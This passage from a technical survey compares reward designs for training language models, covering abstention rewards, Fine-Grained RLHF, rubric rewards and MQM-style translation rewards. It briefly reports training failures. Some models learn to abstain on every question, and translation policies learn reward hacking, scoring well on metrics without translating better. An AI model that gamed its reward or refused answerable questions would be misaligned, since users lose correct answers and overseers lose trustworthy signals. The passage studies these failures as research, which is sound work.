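| Llama, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Llama, from memory | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |

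The two-value reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. In three of the four rows it also produced more hallucinations than the untrained model. Compared with the two-value reward, the three-value reward reduced hallucinations by 29 to 58 percentage points and accuracy by 6 to 10 points. Since the two versions differ only in the reward, this is good evidence that separating the two kinds of failure reduced hallucinations.

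Wei and colleagues rank methods by truthfulness, which they define as accuracy minus the hallucination rate. This is the average of the reward they trained on, so it favours their method. The separate figures in the table allow a fairer test. In each row, the three-value model scores higher than the two-value model if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.3 of the reward for a correct answer. Someone who thinks a hallucination does less harm than that should prefer the two-value model, but few users would think so.

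TruthRL also did better overall than other methods that teach abstention. R-Tuning samples 256 answers to each training question, relabels the question with "I don't know" if all of them are wrong, and then trains the model to imitate the labels. Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback also teaches models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. For Llama with documents, 48.8% of answers were wrong with R-Tuning and 35.4% with knowledge feedback, compared with 18.8% with TruthRL. For Qwen from memory, R-Tuning had slightly fewer wrong answers than TruthRL (11.3% against 12.9%) and was marginally ahead on truthfulness on two of the four question sets, but it answered only 9.8% of questions correctly, compared with 18.6% for TruthRL.

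On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL version of Llama abstained 84.5% of the time and hallucinated 15.5% of the time. The two-value version hallucinated on nearly all of them. The gains were smaller for larger models that hallucinated less to begin with. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average hallucination rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. On MuSiQue, where questions need several steps, both main models still gave more wrong answers than correct ones in both conditions, so they would have scored higher on the paper's measure by always abstaining.

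### Changing the value of an abstention

Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining, a, while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it earns more than abstaining only when p is above (1 + a)/2. The results below are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
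|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rose and errors fell as the threshold went up, in line with the derivation. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best choice, but their measure also scores an abstention as 0, which determines much of the result in advance. If an abstention is worth half a correct answer, the last row scores about 52 and the middle row about 49.

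Another variation gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. This did not help the three-value reward. Llama's average truthfulness fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2, perhaps because the list of failed questions was made before training and went out of date as the model improved.

Pairwise rankings can also express a preference for admitting ignorance over inventing an answer. The researchers built pairs in which "I don't know" ranked above a wrong answer on the same failed questions, and a correct answer ranked above a wrong one on the others. Direct Preference Optimization on these pairs left 51.1% of Llama's answers wrong. Repeating the process with new pairs lowered this to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. These results don't show that rankings are a worse format, because GRPO also had the advantage of scoring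 new answers throughout training.

### Models that learned to abstain on everything

*KARL* (2026) finds that a fixed reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer often drives a model to abstain on every question early in training. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, they all earn 0, so every advantage is 0 and learning stops. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led models trained to answer questions by searching to refuse 99.9% of the time when reinforcement learning started from scratch.

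*KARL* traces the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, abstaining always earns the higher reward, so training makes it more likely. A model that is right 10% of the time will produce no correct answer in about 66% of groups of four, even if it could have learned to answer well with more practice. The threshold derivation treats the chance of being right as fixed, but training is supposed to raise it.

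The original GRPO makes this worse by dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In a group of three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of about 1.73 whether it earns 0.05 or a full point more than a wrong answer. A tiny reward for abstaining can therefore have a large effect, which may explain the result in *To Answer or to Abstain*.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of the collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Its title refers to a second problem, which is that abstention can disable the penalty that normally keeps a policy near its starting point.

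When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers during training with a simple rule-based verifier, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and answered almost none correctly. They attribute this to the verifier's inability to recognise partly correct or differently worded answers. If a verifier marks most good answers as wrong, abstaining is the best policy under the reward.

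TruthRL's main runs did not collapse, possibly because the models already answered many training questions correctly and the verifier marked those answers as correct. When given documents, the untrained versions got about 49% of CRAG questions right. The studies support the three-value reward for models that start with reasonable accuracy and have a reliable verifier. They also show that a scoring rule can have the right incentives in theory and still fail as a training signal.

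### Who chooses the penalty

The threshold formula converts a level of caution into a penalty, but someone still has to choose the level. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym is less harmful than inventing a capacity limit for a lift, and that overstating such a limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. A single penalty for all errors doesn't reflect these differences. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1, because the threshold depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

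Stating the penalty in the prompt makes the choice of penalty visible, and Kalai and colleagues argue that even an arbitrary threshold is then a fair test. They concede that real users rarely specify one. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues that asks users for a risk score t between 0 and 1 and sets the reward for abstaining to 2t − 1. If correct and wrong answers earn +1 and −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct exceeds t. The threshold is then set by the users, who bear the consequences of an error, provided that they can quantify those consequences.

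Another approach postpones the choice between answering and admitting ignorance. Damani and colleagues (2025) train a model to give an answer along with a confidence c. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between c and that number. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 if it reports 60% confidence and only 0.27 if it reports 90%, so the reward favors honest reporting. Users can then ignore answers below whatever confidence they require. Wei and colleagues object that such a model always answers, and so still gives false answers to questions beyond its knowledge. This drawback is serious if users don't look at the confidence, but minor if software filters the answers first.

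### What a third value can and cannot separate

The TruthRL results contradict the strongest form of the claim about scalar rewards, that a single number cannot distinguish between types of error. A single number can if designers know the types in advance, can detect them reliably, and can place them on one scale of badness. Abstention meets all three conditions unusually well. The TruthRL prompt told models to write "I don't know" in a marked place, which makes an abstention very easy to detect. False facts are much harder to detect, as the disagreements between crowdworkers in the 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues showed.

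The third value also gives no information about the errors that remain. In the earlier example, a leaflet with a false year for a painkiller would get −1, as would one with the right year and a false dose. The reward doesn't identify the false fact or its cause, which might be a gap in the model's knowledge, a misread document or a copying error. For longer texts such as biographies, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they note that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods. They call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy" because it ignores the size of an error and the many ways of expressing partial doubt.

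Designers could add more values, for example −0.5 for an omission and −1 for a false fact. As with the leaflets earlier, though, two omissions would receive the same total penalty as one false fact. The learning algorithm also treats every difference between two numbers as a difference in quality. If a designer considers a missing warning and a false year equally bad, they should honestly get the same number, but then the reward again fails to distinguish them. Different numbers would distinguish them, but would train the policy to prefer one fault to the other.

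## Separate rewards for separate kinds of error

Developers can train a separate reward model for each type of error and have each one score only the parts of an answer it applies to, instead of adding more values to one scale. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) built such a system and called it Fine-Grained RLHF.

### Three error types and where annotators marked them

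The main task was to answer ambiguous factual questions in a short paragraph, using Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. For example, a complete answer to "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" names both Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him that year. The dataset, QA-Feedback, has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. Wu and colleagues first trained a small model, T5-large, to imitate human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions. Annotators then marked errors in this model's answers to the remaining training questions and the development questions.

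| Error type | Unit | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, divided at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| False or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

The agreement figures come from 300 answers that two people marked independently. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers chose units large enough for agreement to be reasonably high. Some of the agreement is due to chance, since about three quarters of the answers lacked information and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 63% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 85% agreement is roughly 0.6.

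The agreement on facts is much better than one might expect from the 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues, in which crowdworkers missed most false facts. Wu's annotators had an easier job because they had a reference answer and only had to compare each sentence with the passages they were given. The researchers had also selected 15 annotators from about 70 submissions to a qualification test.

Annotators did not check a phrase for accuracy if they had already marked it as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so a false aside counted only as irrelevant. Of the marked phrases, 76% had one of these faults and 24% were false facts, but the answers may have contained false facts that the 24% leaves out.

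Marking errors and giving preferences each took about six minutes per question, while writing an answer from scratch took about 15. Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback takes no longer to collect than preferences, which is true per question. But in those six minutes, the preference annotators compared four answers in all six possible pairs, while the error annotators marked only one answer and wrote a corrected version of it.

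### The combined reward

Each error type has its own reward model. The relevance and fact models give +1 to a unit without an error and −1 to a unit with one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a score with no fixed range. It learns from pairs of answers, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary preference model, but the preferred answer in each pair is the one with less missing information. A pairwise ranking can therefore capture a specific type of error if the answers are compared only on that type.

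The reward for word t of an answer is:

r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ [unit j of type k ends at t] × wₖ × Rₖ(j) − β × log[P(t) / P₀(t)]

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Rₖ(j) is the score that reward model k gives to unit j, and wₖ is the weight of that error type. The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. P(t) and P₀(t) are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model, respectively, give to the word, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

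Wu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a learning algorithm that estimates, at each word, how much reward is still to come. PPO makes a word more probable if the rewards that follow it exceed the estimate and less probable if they fall short. Nearby rewards count most, so a penalty at the end of a false sentence mainly affects the words in and just before that sentence.

Suppose the painkiller leaflet has three sentences, which state what the drug treats, the year it came onto the market and the warning about alcohol. The year is false. None of the sentences contains a comma, all are relevant, and the completeness model gives the leaflet a score of 1. Leaving out the drift penalty, the rewards are:

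| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the drug treats | +0.3 | +0.5 | | 0.8 |
| False year | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| Alcohol warning | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 1.1 |
| Whole leaflet | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

If the weight for facts doubles to 1.0, the total rises to 2.2, because two of the three sentences are true. Training compares the leaflet with other possible answers, so the higher total doesn't mean that the false year has become more acceptable. The next table adds a version with the correct year and another that omits the year and gets a completeness score of −1.

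| Version | Total with a fact weight of 0.5 | Total with a fact weight of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct year | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| False year | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| No year | 1.3 | 2.3 |

With the standard weights, inventing a year earns a higher reward than leaving it out if the completeness model counts the invented year as an answer. Leaving it out earns more only when the weight for facts is above 0.9. Pass/fail grading presents the same choice between guessing and abstaining, and using separate reward models does not resolve it.

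### Results for each error type

Wu and colleagues compared their model with three others: the starting model, a fully supervised model that imitated human-written answers to all the training questions, and a model trained by RLHF on the preferences. Annotators marked the errors in answers to 200 test questions.

Fine-Grained RLHF produced fewer false facts than the starting model, the preference-trained model or the fully supervised model. It also produced fewer irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases than the first two, but not fewer than the fully supervised model. Preference training greatly reduced false facts but made such phrases more common than in the starting model. For missing information, annotators compared pairs of answers directly.

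| Fine-Grained RLHF compared with | More complete | Tie | Less complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Fully supervised model | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| Preference-trained model | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |

Annotators also judged overall quality. They preferred the fine-grained model's answer in 61 cases (30.5%) and the preference-trained model's in 49 (24.5%), with ties in the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance. The fine-grained model's lead in completeness, 39 wins against 19, is much less likely to be due to chance.

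The reward models also scored the answers to all 948 test questions.

| Model | Sentence parts without a relevance error | Sentences without a false fact | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Fully supervised | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |
| Preference-trained | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These scores favour Fine-Grained RLHF because they come from the same three reward models used to train it. The reward models were also rather inaccurate. The fact model matched the annotators' labels on 77.8% of sentences, while always predicting "no error" would have been right about two thirds of the time. On ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and doesn't depend on the reward models, the fine-grained and preference-trained models scored almost the same (49.93 and 49.84). The human evaluation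 is better evidence, although its annotators used the same error definitions as the training labels.

### Changing the weights

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues changed the weight for relevance and kept the other two fixed.

| Relevance weight | Sentence parts without a relevance error | Sentences without a false fact | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
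| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

The researchers read 30 of the examples, and 24 followed this pattern. Raising the weight for relevance made answers shorter and more direct, but also less complete and less accurate, even though the weight for facts had not changed.

The formula helps to explain the pattern. Suppose the model copies a true but irrelevant two-part sentence from a passage. It gains 0.5 for facts and loses the relevance weight twice, once for each part. The sentence lowers the reward by 0.3 when the weight is 0.4, and by 0.1 when the weight is 0.3. When the weight is 0.2, the sentence raises the reward by 0.1, so the model is rewarded for padding. Copied sentences are also usually accurate, which raises the share of sentences without a false fact.

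Removing a reward model had larger effects. Without the relevance model, answers got about three quarters longer because the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the fact model, answers got about a quarter shorter, and the share of sentences without a false fact fell from 82.5% to 64.0% on the development questions, below the starting model's 73.5%. The policy had learnt to answer without using the passages, and often made things up.

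### More frequent rewards or typed rewards

Fine-Grained RLHF differs from preference training in two ways. It gives rewards throughout the answer instead of only at the end, and it ties each reward to a type of error. The gains could come from either change.

Wu and colleagues' other experiment covered only one type of error, toxic language, and varied how often the model was rewarded. GPT-2 large continued web texts known to provoke offensive output. The reward came from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector that scores text from 0 to 1. In one version, the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward.

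If the toxicity score is 0 at the start and then 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 after three sentences, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. They add up to −0.5, while the whole-text reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For any continuation, the sum of the sentence rewards is the whole-text reward minus 1, so both rank continuations in the same order. The sentence rewards add only information about where the toxicity arose.

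The researchers took the score of the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt, then averaged these scores across prompts. They measured fluency by perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untrained | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence rewards reduced toxicity by 0.111, compared with 0.062 for whole-text rewards, while doing less damage to fluency and taking fewer training steps. The comparison is imperfect because Wu and colleagues tuned each version separately and ended up with a weaker drift penalty for the sentence rewards, and because Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score. Even so, the result suggests that giving rewards more often can produce large gains on its own, so it may account for much of the improvement in question answering.

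No ablation in the paper isolates the effect of error types. Removing one reward model removes both an error type and its rewards, so the two effects are again confounded. A proper test would keep a reward for every sentence but merge the labels, so that the policy learnt only that a sentence contained some error. The difference in performance between that model and the full system would show the benefit of separating error types.

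The completeness reward, like a preference reward, arrives only once per answer. Without it, the completeness score on the development questions fell from 0.266 to 0.123, and ROUGE fell from 44.29 to 43.61. This is a little evidence that a typed reward can affect its own error type without being more frequent than a preference reward. But removing the reward also removed a goal, so the result doesn't show that the policy learns more when the same judgement comes with a label.

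The quality of the reward models is another possible cause. The preference model predicted annotators' choices only 57.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing, while the completeness model was right for 70.9% of its pairs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers built the completeness model's training pairs automatically from the corrected answers. But Wu and colleagues report that annotators agreed more about each error type than about preferences, which they attribute to the error types being defined more concretely. Separating error types may therefore help mainly before policy training, by making annotators' judgements more consistent.

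### Rubrics written for each question

Three fixed error types are too general for many tasks. A rubric instead lists criteria for a particular question, such as "recommends about 150 units in the first four hours". Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists to train a model on medical and scientific questions, where programs usually can't check the answers. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and a language model acting as judge decides whether the answer meets it (cⱼ = 1) or not (cⱼ = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

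reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Larger models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. A rubric with a single criterion, "the final answer is correct", is equivalent to an ordinary outcome reward.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried an implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. It did best overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that other models grade with physicians' rubrics. The improvement was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of four general criteria, such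 as accuracy and concision, worked less well than rubrics written for each question.

The most informative experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on another 1,000. All the versions in the table used a single overall rating as the reward and differed only in what the judge could see besides the question and answer.

| Additional material for the judge | HealthBench score |
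|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the fourth, and turning that answer into a rubric added the other 4.2. The policy always received a single rating rather than a separate reward for each criterion, so the gains came from better-informed judgements. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which probably favours models trained with them.

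The importance labels did not help. In a further test, the model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the labels ("essential", "important" and so on), 37.2% without the pitfall criteria, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. The small differences may be noise, because what appears to be the same training recipe scored 35.9% in the previous table. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at anticipating the mistakes that pitfall criteria should describe.

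Others have since added rubrics to tasks that already have a verifier. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize faulty reasoning steps even when the final answer is correct, which a pass/fail reward would not do. It also reports a study in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards outperformed using either alone.

### Counting errors in image captions

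*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) comes closer to testing error labels, because every version of its reward is one number per answer. The task is to write long, detailed captions for images. A model can avoid false claims by describing very little of the image, so a useful reward also has to account for omissions.

The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences between the new caption and a reference caption. It checks each difference against the image, because the reference may also be wrong. It then gives each error in either caption a type, such as a wrong count or a missing detail, and a severity level. Matters of style are level 1, omissions are level 2 and most false claims are level 3. The standard weights for the three levels are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. This approach resembles the older use of error weights to grade machine translation.

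With D differences and a weighted error total of E for the new caption, the simpler of the two rewards is:

reward = 1 − E / (1.6 × D)

Suppose the judge finds five differences, and the new caption has one false claim and one omission. Then E = 1.6 + 1.25 = 2.85, and the reward is 1 − 2.85/8, or about 0.64. The other version, the relative reward, also counts the reference caption's errors, E′:

reward = 0.5 − 0.5 × (E − E′) / (1.6 × D)

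If the reference has one omission, this reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.6/8 = 0.4. It is below 0.5 because the new caption has the worse errors.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the same images with a holistic reward, where the judge scored each caption from 0 to 10. This reduced false claims quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. The holistic reward lowered the average score on a public captioning benchmark from 69.5 before reinforcement learning to 67.9 when the judge had a reference caption and 65.8 when it did not. The relative reward raised the average to 71.5, and the simpler reward left it almost unchanged at 69.3. On object counting, the relative reward raised the score from 44.1 to 49.8, while the holistic reward with a reference lowered it to 37.0.

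The results were less consistent on five visual question-answering tests. The relative reward again did best, averaging 63.5, but the holistic reward with a reference (61.3) slightly outperformed the simpler error count (60.7).

*ClaimDiff-RL* removes the difference in frequency, but the error-counting judge also did more work than the holistic judge. It had to list differences and verify them one at a time, which might have helped even if it had never named an error type. The type names don't enter the reward formula. A wrong colour and a wrong count of the same severity receive the same penalty, so the type affects the reward only through the severity that the judge assigns.

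The effect of severity is easier to isolate. The researchers trained three models with the relative reward but different weights, then counted errors per caption on 160 images with human-written descriptions.

| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Heavier weights for serious errors gave fewer false claims and more omissions. That direction is expected, but the size of the change from the second row to the third is surprising, because the penalty for an omission only fell from 78% to 75% of the penalty for a false claim. With only 160 images and one result per setting, some of the difference may be chance. The counts also depend on Gemini, which was the judge in training too. Human experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87%. The rank correlation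 between its counts and GPT-5.2's was 0.54 for false claims and only 0.33 for omissions.

### Whether a weighted sum merges the types again

All these methods eventually add the errors together, so different faults can still produce the same total, as with the leaflets earlier. One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics shows how serious this can be. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the safe initial dose is about 150. The rubric has seven criteria, whose weights total 5.3.

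Suppose answer A shows the calculation correctly and then recommends all 780 units at once. It fails the criteria for the safe dose (1.0), for explaining why the first dose is only partial (0.7) and for mentioning the risk of overcorrection (0.9). If the judge gives it full credit for its working, its reward is 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. Answer B recommends 150 units and explains why, but leaves out the formula, the working, the patient's measurements and their interpretation. It loses 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.7 and gets 2.6/5.3, or 0.49, so training would slightly favour answer A despite its dangerous dose.

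The usual reply is that developers can at least see and adjust the weights. A developer who notices this problem can raise the weight for the safe dose from 1.0 to 3.0 without collecting new preferences. Answer A then gets 2.7/7.3, or 0.37, and answer B gets 4.6/7.3, or 0.63. With a single overall score, the same trade-off exists but is hidden in the judge. *ClaimDiff-RL* instructed its holistic judge to penalize false claims more than omissions but did not specify how much more, which may be one reason the captions became so short.

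Separate rewards let developers see which errors a model makes. Wu and colleagues changed the balance of errors by changing the weights, as did *ClaimDiff-RL*. But explicit weights do not always give better results. The best rubric method in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments had none, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. In at least one image-generation test, detailed labels did worse than overall ratings.

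Fine-Grained RLHF distinguishes some errors by placing each penalty next to the error, so a false second sentence and a false third sentence produce different patterns of reward. But rewards at the same place are added together, so a penalty can be cancelled, or two different errors can get the same total. In the leaflet, an irrelevant but true sentence with one part gets −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, and a relevant but false one gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If the weights were equal, both would get 0, and the reward would not distinguish the irrelevant sentence from the false one.

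## Error categories and severities in machine translation

Translation researchers labelled errors by type and added them up with weights before developers of language models took up the idea. They had already tried simpler formats at WMT, the field's annual conference and competition, which began in 2006 with five-point ratings, used rankings of competing translations from 2008 to 2016, and moved to a single score on a continuous scale in 2017.

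### Spans, categories and severities

Two EU research projects developed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) between 2012 and 2018. Annotators using MQM mark errors instead of giving a score. For each error, they highlight the affected text (the span), pick a category from a list and assign a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted the scheme for general translation. The main categories in this version are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. Most have subcategories. Accuracy, for example, covers additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated text.

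A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning, and a neutral mark records only a preference. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, which is usually a sentence or two. If a segment is too garbled for them to pick out individual errors, they label the whole segment a "non-translation".

A major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, a non-translation 25 and a neutral mark 0. The total is averaged over the segment's annotators, so scores range from 0 (perfect) to 25 (the worst possible).

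Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. They chose the weight on statistical grounds, and nobody measured whether a major error is five times as bad for readers as a minor one. The weights suggested in the MQM standard are 10 for major errors and 100 for "critical" errors, a further level that Freitag and colleagues dropped because what counts as critical depends on how the text is used.

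### How expert annotation changed the rankings

Freitag and colleagues applied the scheme to translations from WMT 2020, including some by humans. They used ten translations each of 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Three professional translators annotated every segment. Researchers and translators had produced WMT's own scores for the German translations, while crowdworkers had scored the English ones by comparing each with a reference translation.

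The two methods use different raters and different formats, so the researchers also collected plain ratings from 0 to 6, once from crowdworkers and once from a separate group of professionals. The table shows how six of the translations ranked under each method.

| Translation | WMT score | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: human, heavily paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
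| German: Tohoku system | 3rd | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| German: eTranslation system | 9th | 7th | 7th | 6th |
| English: second human translation | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| English: DiDi system | 2nd of 9 | 9th | 9th | 9th |
| English: THUNLP system | 8th of 9 | 1st | 7th | 7th |

MQM ranked every human translation above every machine translation, while the WMT scores ranked one human translation last in each language. But the professionals' plain ratings also put every human translation above every machine translation, and their ranking of all ten translations was almost identical to MQM's in both languages. Most of the change in ranking therefore came from using professional translators rather than from marking errors.

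The format mattered more for individual segments, where the correlation between the professionals' ratings and MQM was only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues also argue that MQM separates close systems better. The DiDi and Tencent systems differed by 0.04 points on the 0–6 scale and by 0.29 in the paper's table of MQM scores. But MQM scores also vary more, and the two gaps are similar shares of the range between the best and worst machine systems (29% and 35%).

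The categories were more useful for diagnosis than for ranking. In German, machine translations lost 4.3 times as many points to mistranslation as the two standard human translations, but only 0.4 times as many to additions, because human translators sometimes insert words to make a text read well. Among the machine systems, eTranslation ranked first for fluency but fourth for accuracy. The categories added little to the ranking, since counting only the major errors, or only the accuracy errors, gave almost the same order.

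### One sentence annotated in full

Suppose a German leaflet reads "Nehmen Sie höchstens zwei Tabletten am Tag und trinken Sie keinen Alkohol", which means "Take at most two tablets a day and drink no alcohol". A system translates this as "Take at least two tablets a day and drink no alcohols ." An annotator might mark three errors:

| Marked text | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
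| "at least" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "alcohols" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| Space before the full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

Another system writes "Take at most two tablet a day ." The dose is now right, but the alcohol warning has gone.

| Marked text | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "und trinken Sie keinen Alkohol" (in the German) | Accuracy: omission | Major | 5 |
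| "tablet" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| Space before the full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

The first translation could cause an overdose and the second hides a risk, yet both score 6.1. Summing the error weights discards the type of error, as it did in the weighted rewards for language models. The category affects an MQM score only through the special weights for punctuation and non-translations, so a mistranslation and an omission of the same severity always get the same weight.

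Unlike a plain rating, a score added up from error annotations can be recalculated, because the annotations are still available. Others can apply different weights, as Freitag and colleagues point out, for instance by restoring the "critical" level for medical texts. The annotations also record each error's location, which training methods have used more than its category.

### Rewards for each word

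A model can mark the errors used in training. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used xCOMET, a quality-estimation model that highlights errors in a translation and predicts their severity but not their category. A table called a severity map converts each severity into a number, and every word in the highlighted span receives that number as its reward.

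In the simplest version of the method, training with one reward R for the whole sentence maximizes the average of:

R × Σₜ log P(word t)

With word-level rewards, this becomes:

Σₜ R(t) × log P(word t)

The main experiments used PPO, which replaces R(t) with an advantage for each word and limits the size of each update. The map that worked best gives 8 for a correct word, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major one and 1 for a critical one. In "Take at least two tablets a day and drink no alcohols", "at" and "least" get 2 each, "alcohols" gets 4 and the other eight words get 8 each. A sentence-level reward would instead give all eleven words the average, about 6.5, whether they were correct or not.

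An omission leaves no words in the translation to penalize. In the translation without the alcohol warning, every word except "tablet" would get the full 8, unless xCOMET marked a neighbouring word. A format that locates errors precisely can therefore still miss omissions.

Ramos and colleagues first trained each model to imitate human translations, then compared methods for training it further. One baseline averaged the same predicted severities into a sentence-level reward. Another, Contrastive Preference Optimization, used pairs of translations ranked by xCOMET. The table gives English to German scores on COMET22, an automatic metric where higher is better.

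| Model | Imitation only | Preference pairs | Sentence-level severity reward | Word-level severity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Tower | 72.2 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| Gemma | 69.9 | 69.2 | 70.4 | 71.1 |

The last two columns use the same severity judgements, so comparing them is a cleaner test of location than most comparisons of typed rewards for language models, but it doesn't test error types. The metrics are also related to the reward, and a policy can learn to score well on such metrics without translating better. Such reward hacking is common enough in translation that *Mending the Holes* (2026) is devoted to reducing it.

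Human ratings were less favourable to the word-level model. On 200 short segments translated by NLLB, two professional translators gave it 66.9 and 56.1 out of 100, and gave a sentence-level model 66.8 and 57.6. On a newer test set with longer texts, translated by Tower, the word-level model led by 2.3 points, and its advantage grew with length. This makes sense, because it is harder to locate a fault from a single score when the text is long.

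### Severity weights as rewards

The default MQM weights did not work as rewards. The next table compares five severity maps for NLLB translating from English to French. Imitation alone scored 86.01 in this setting.

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
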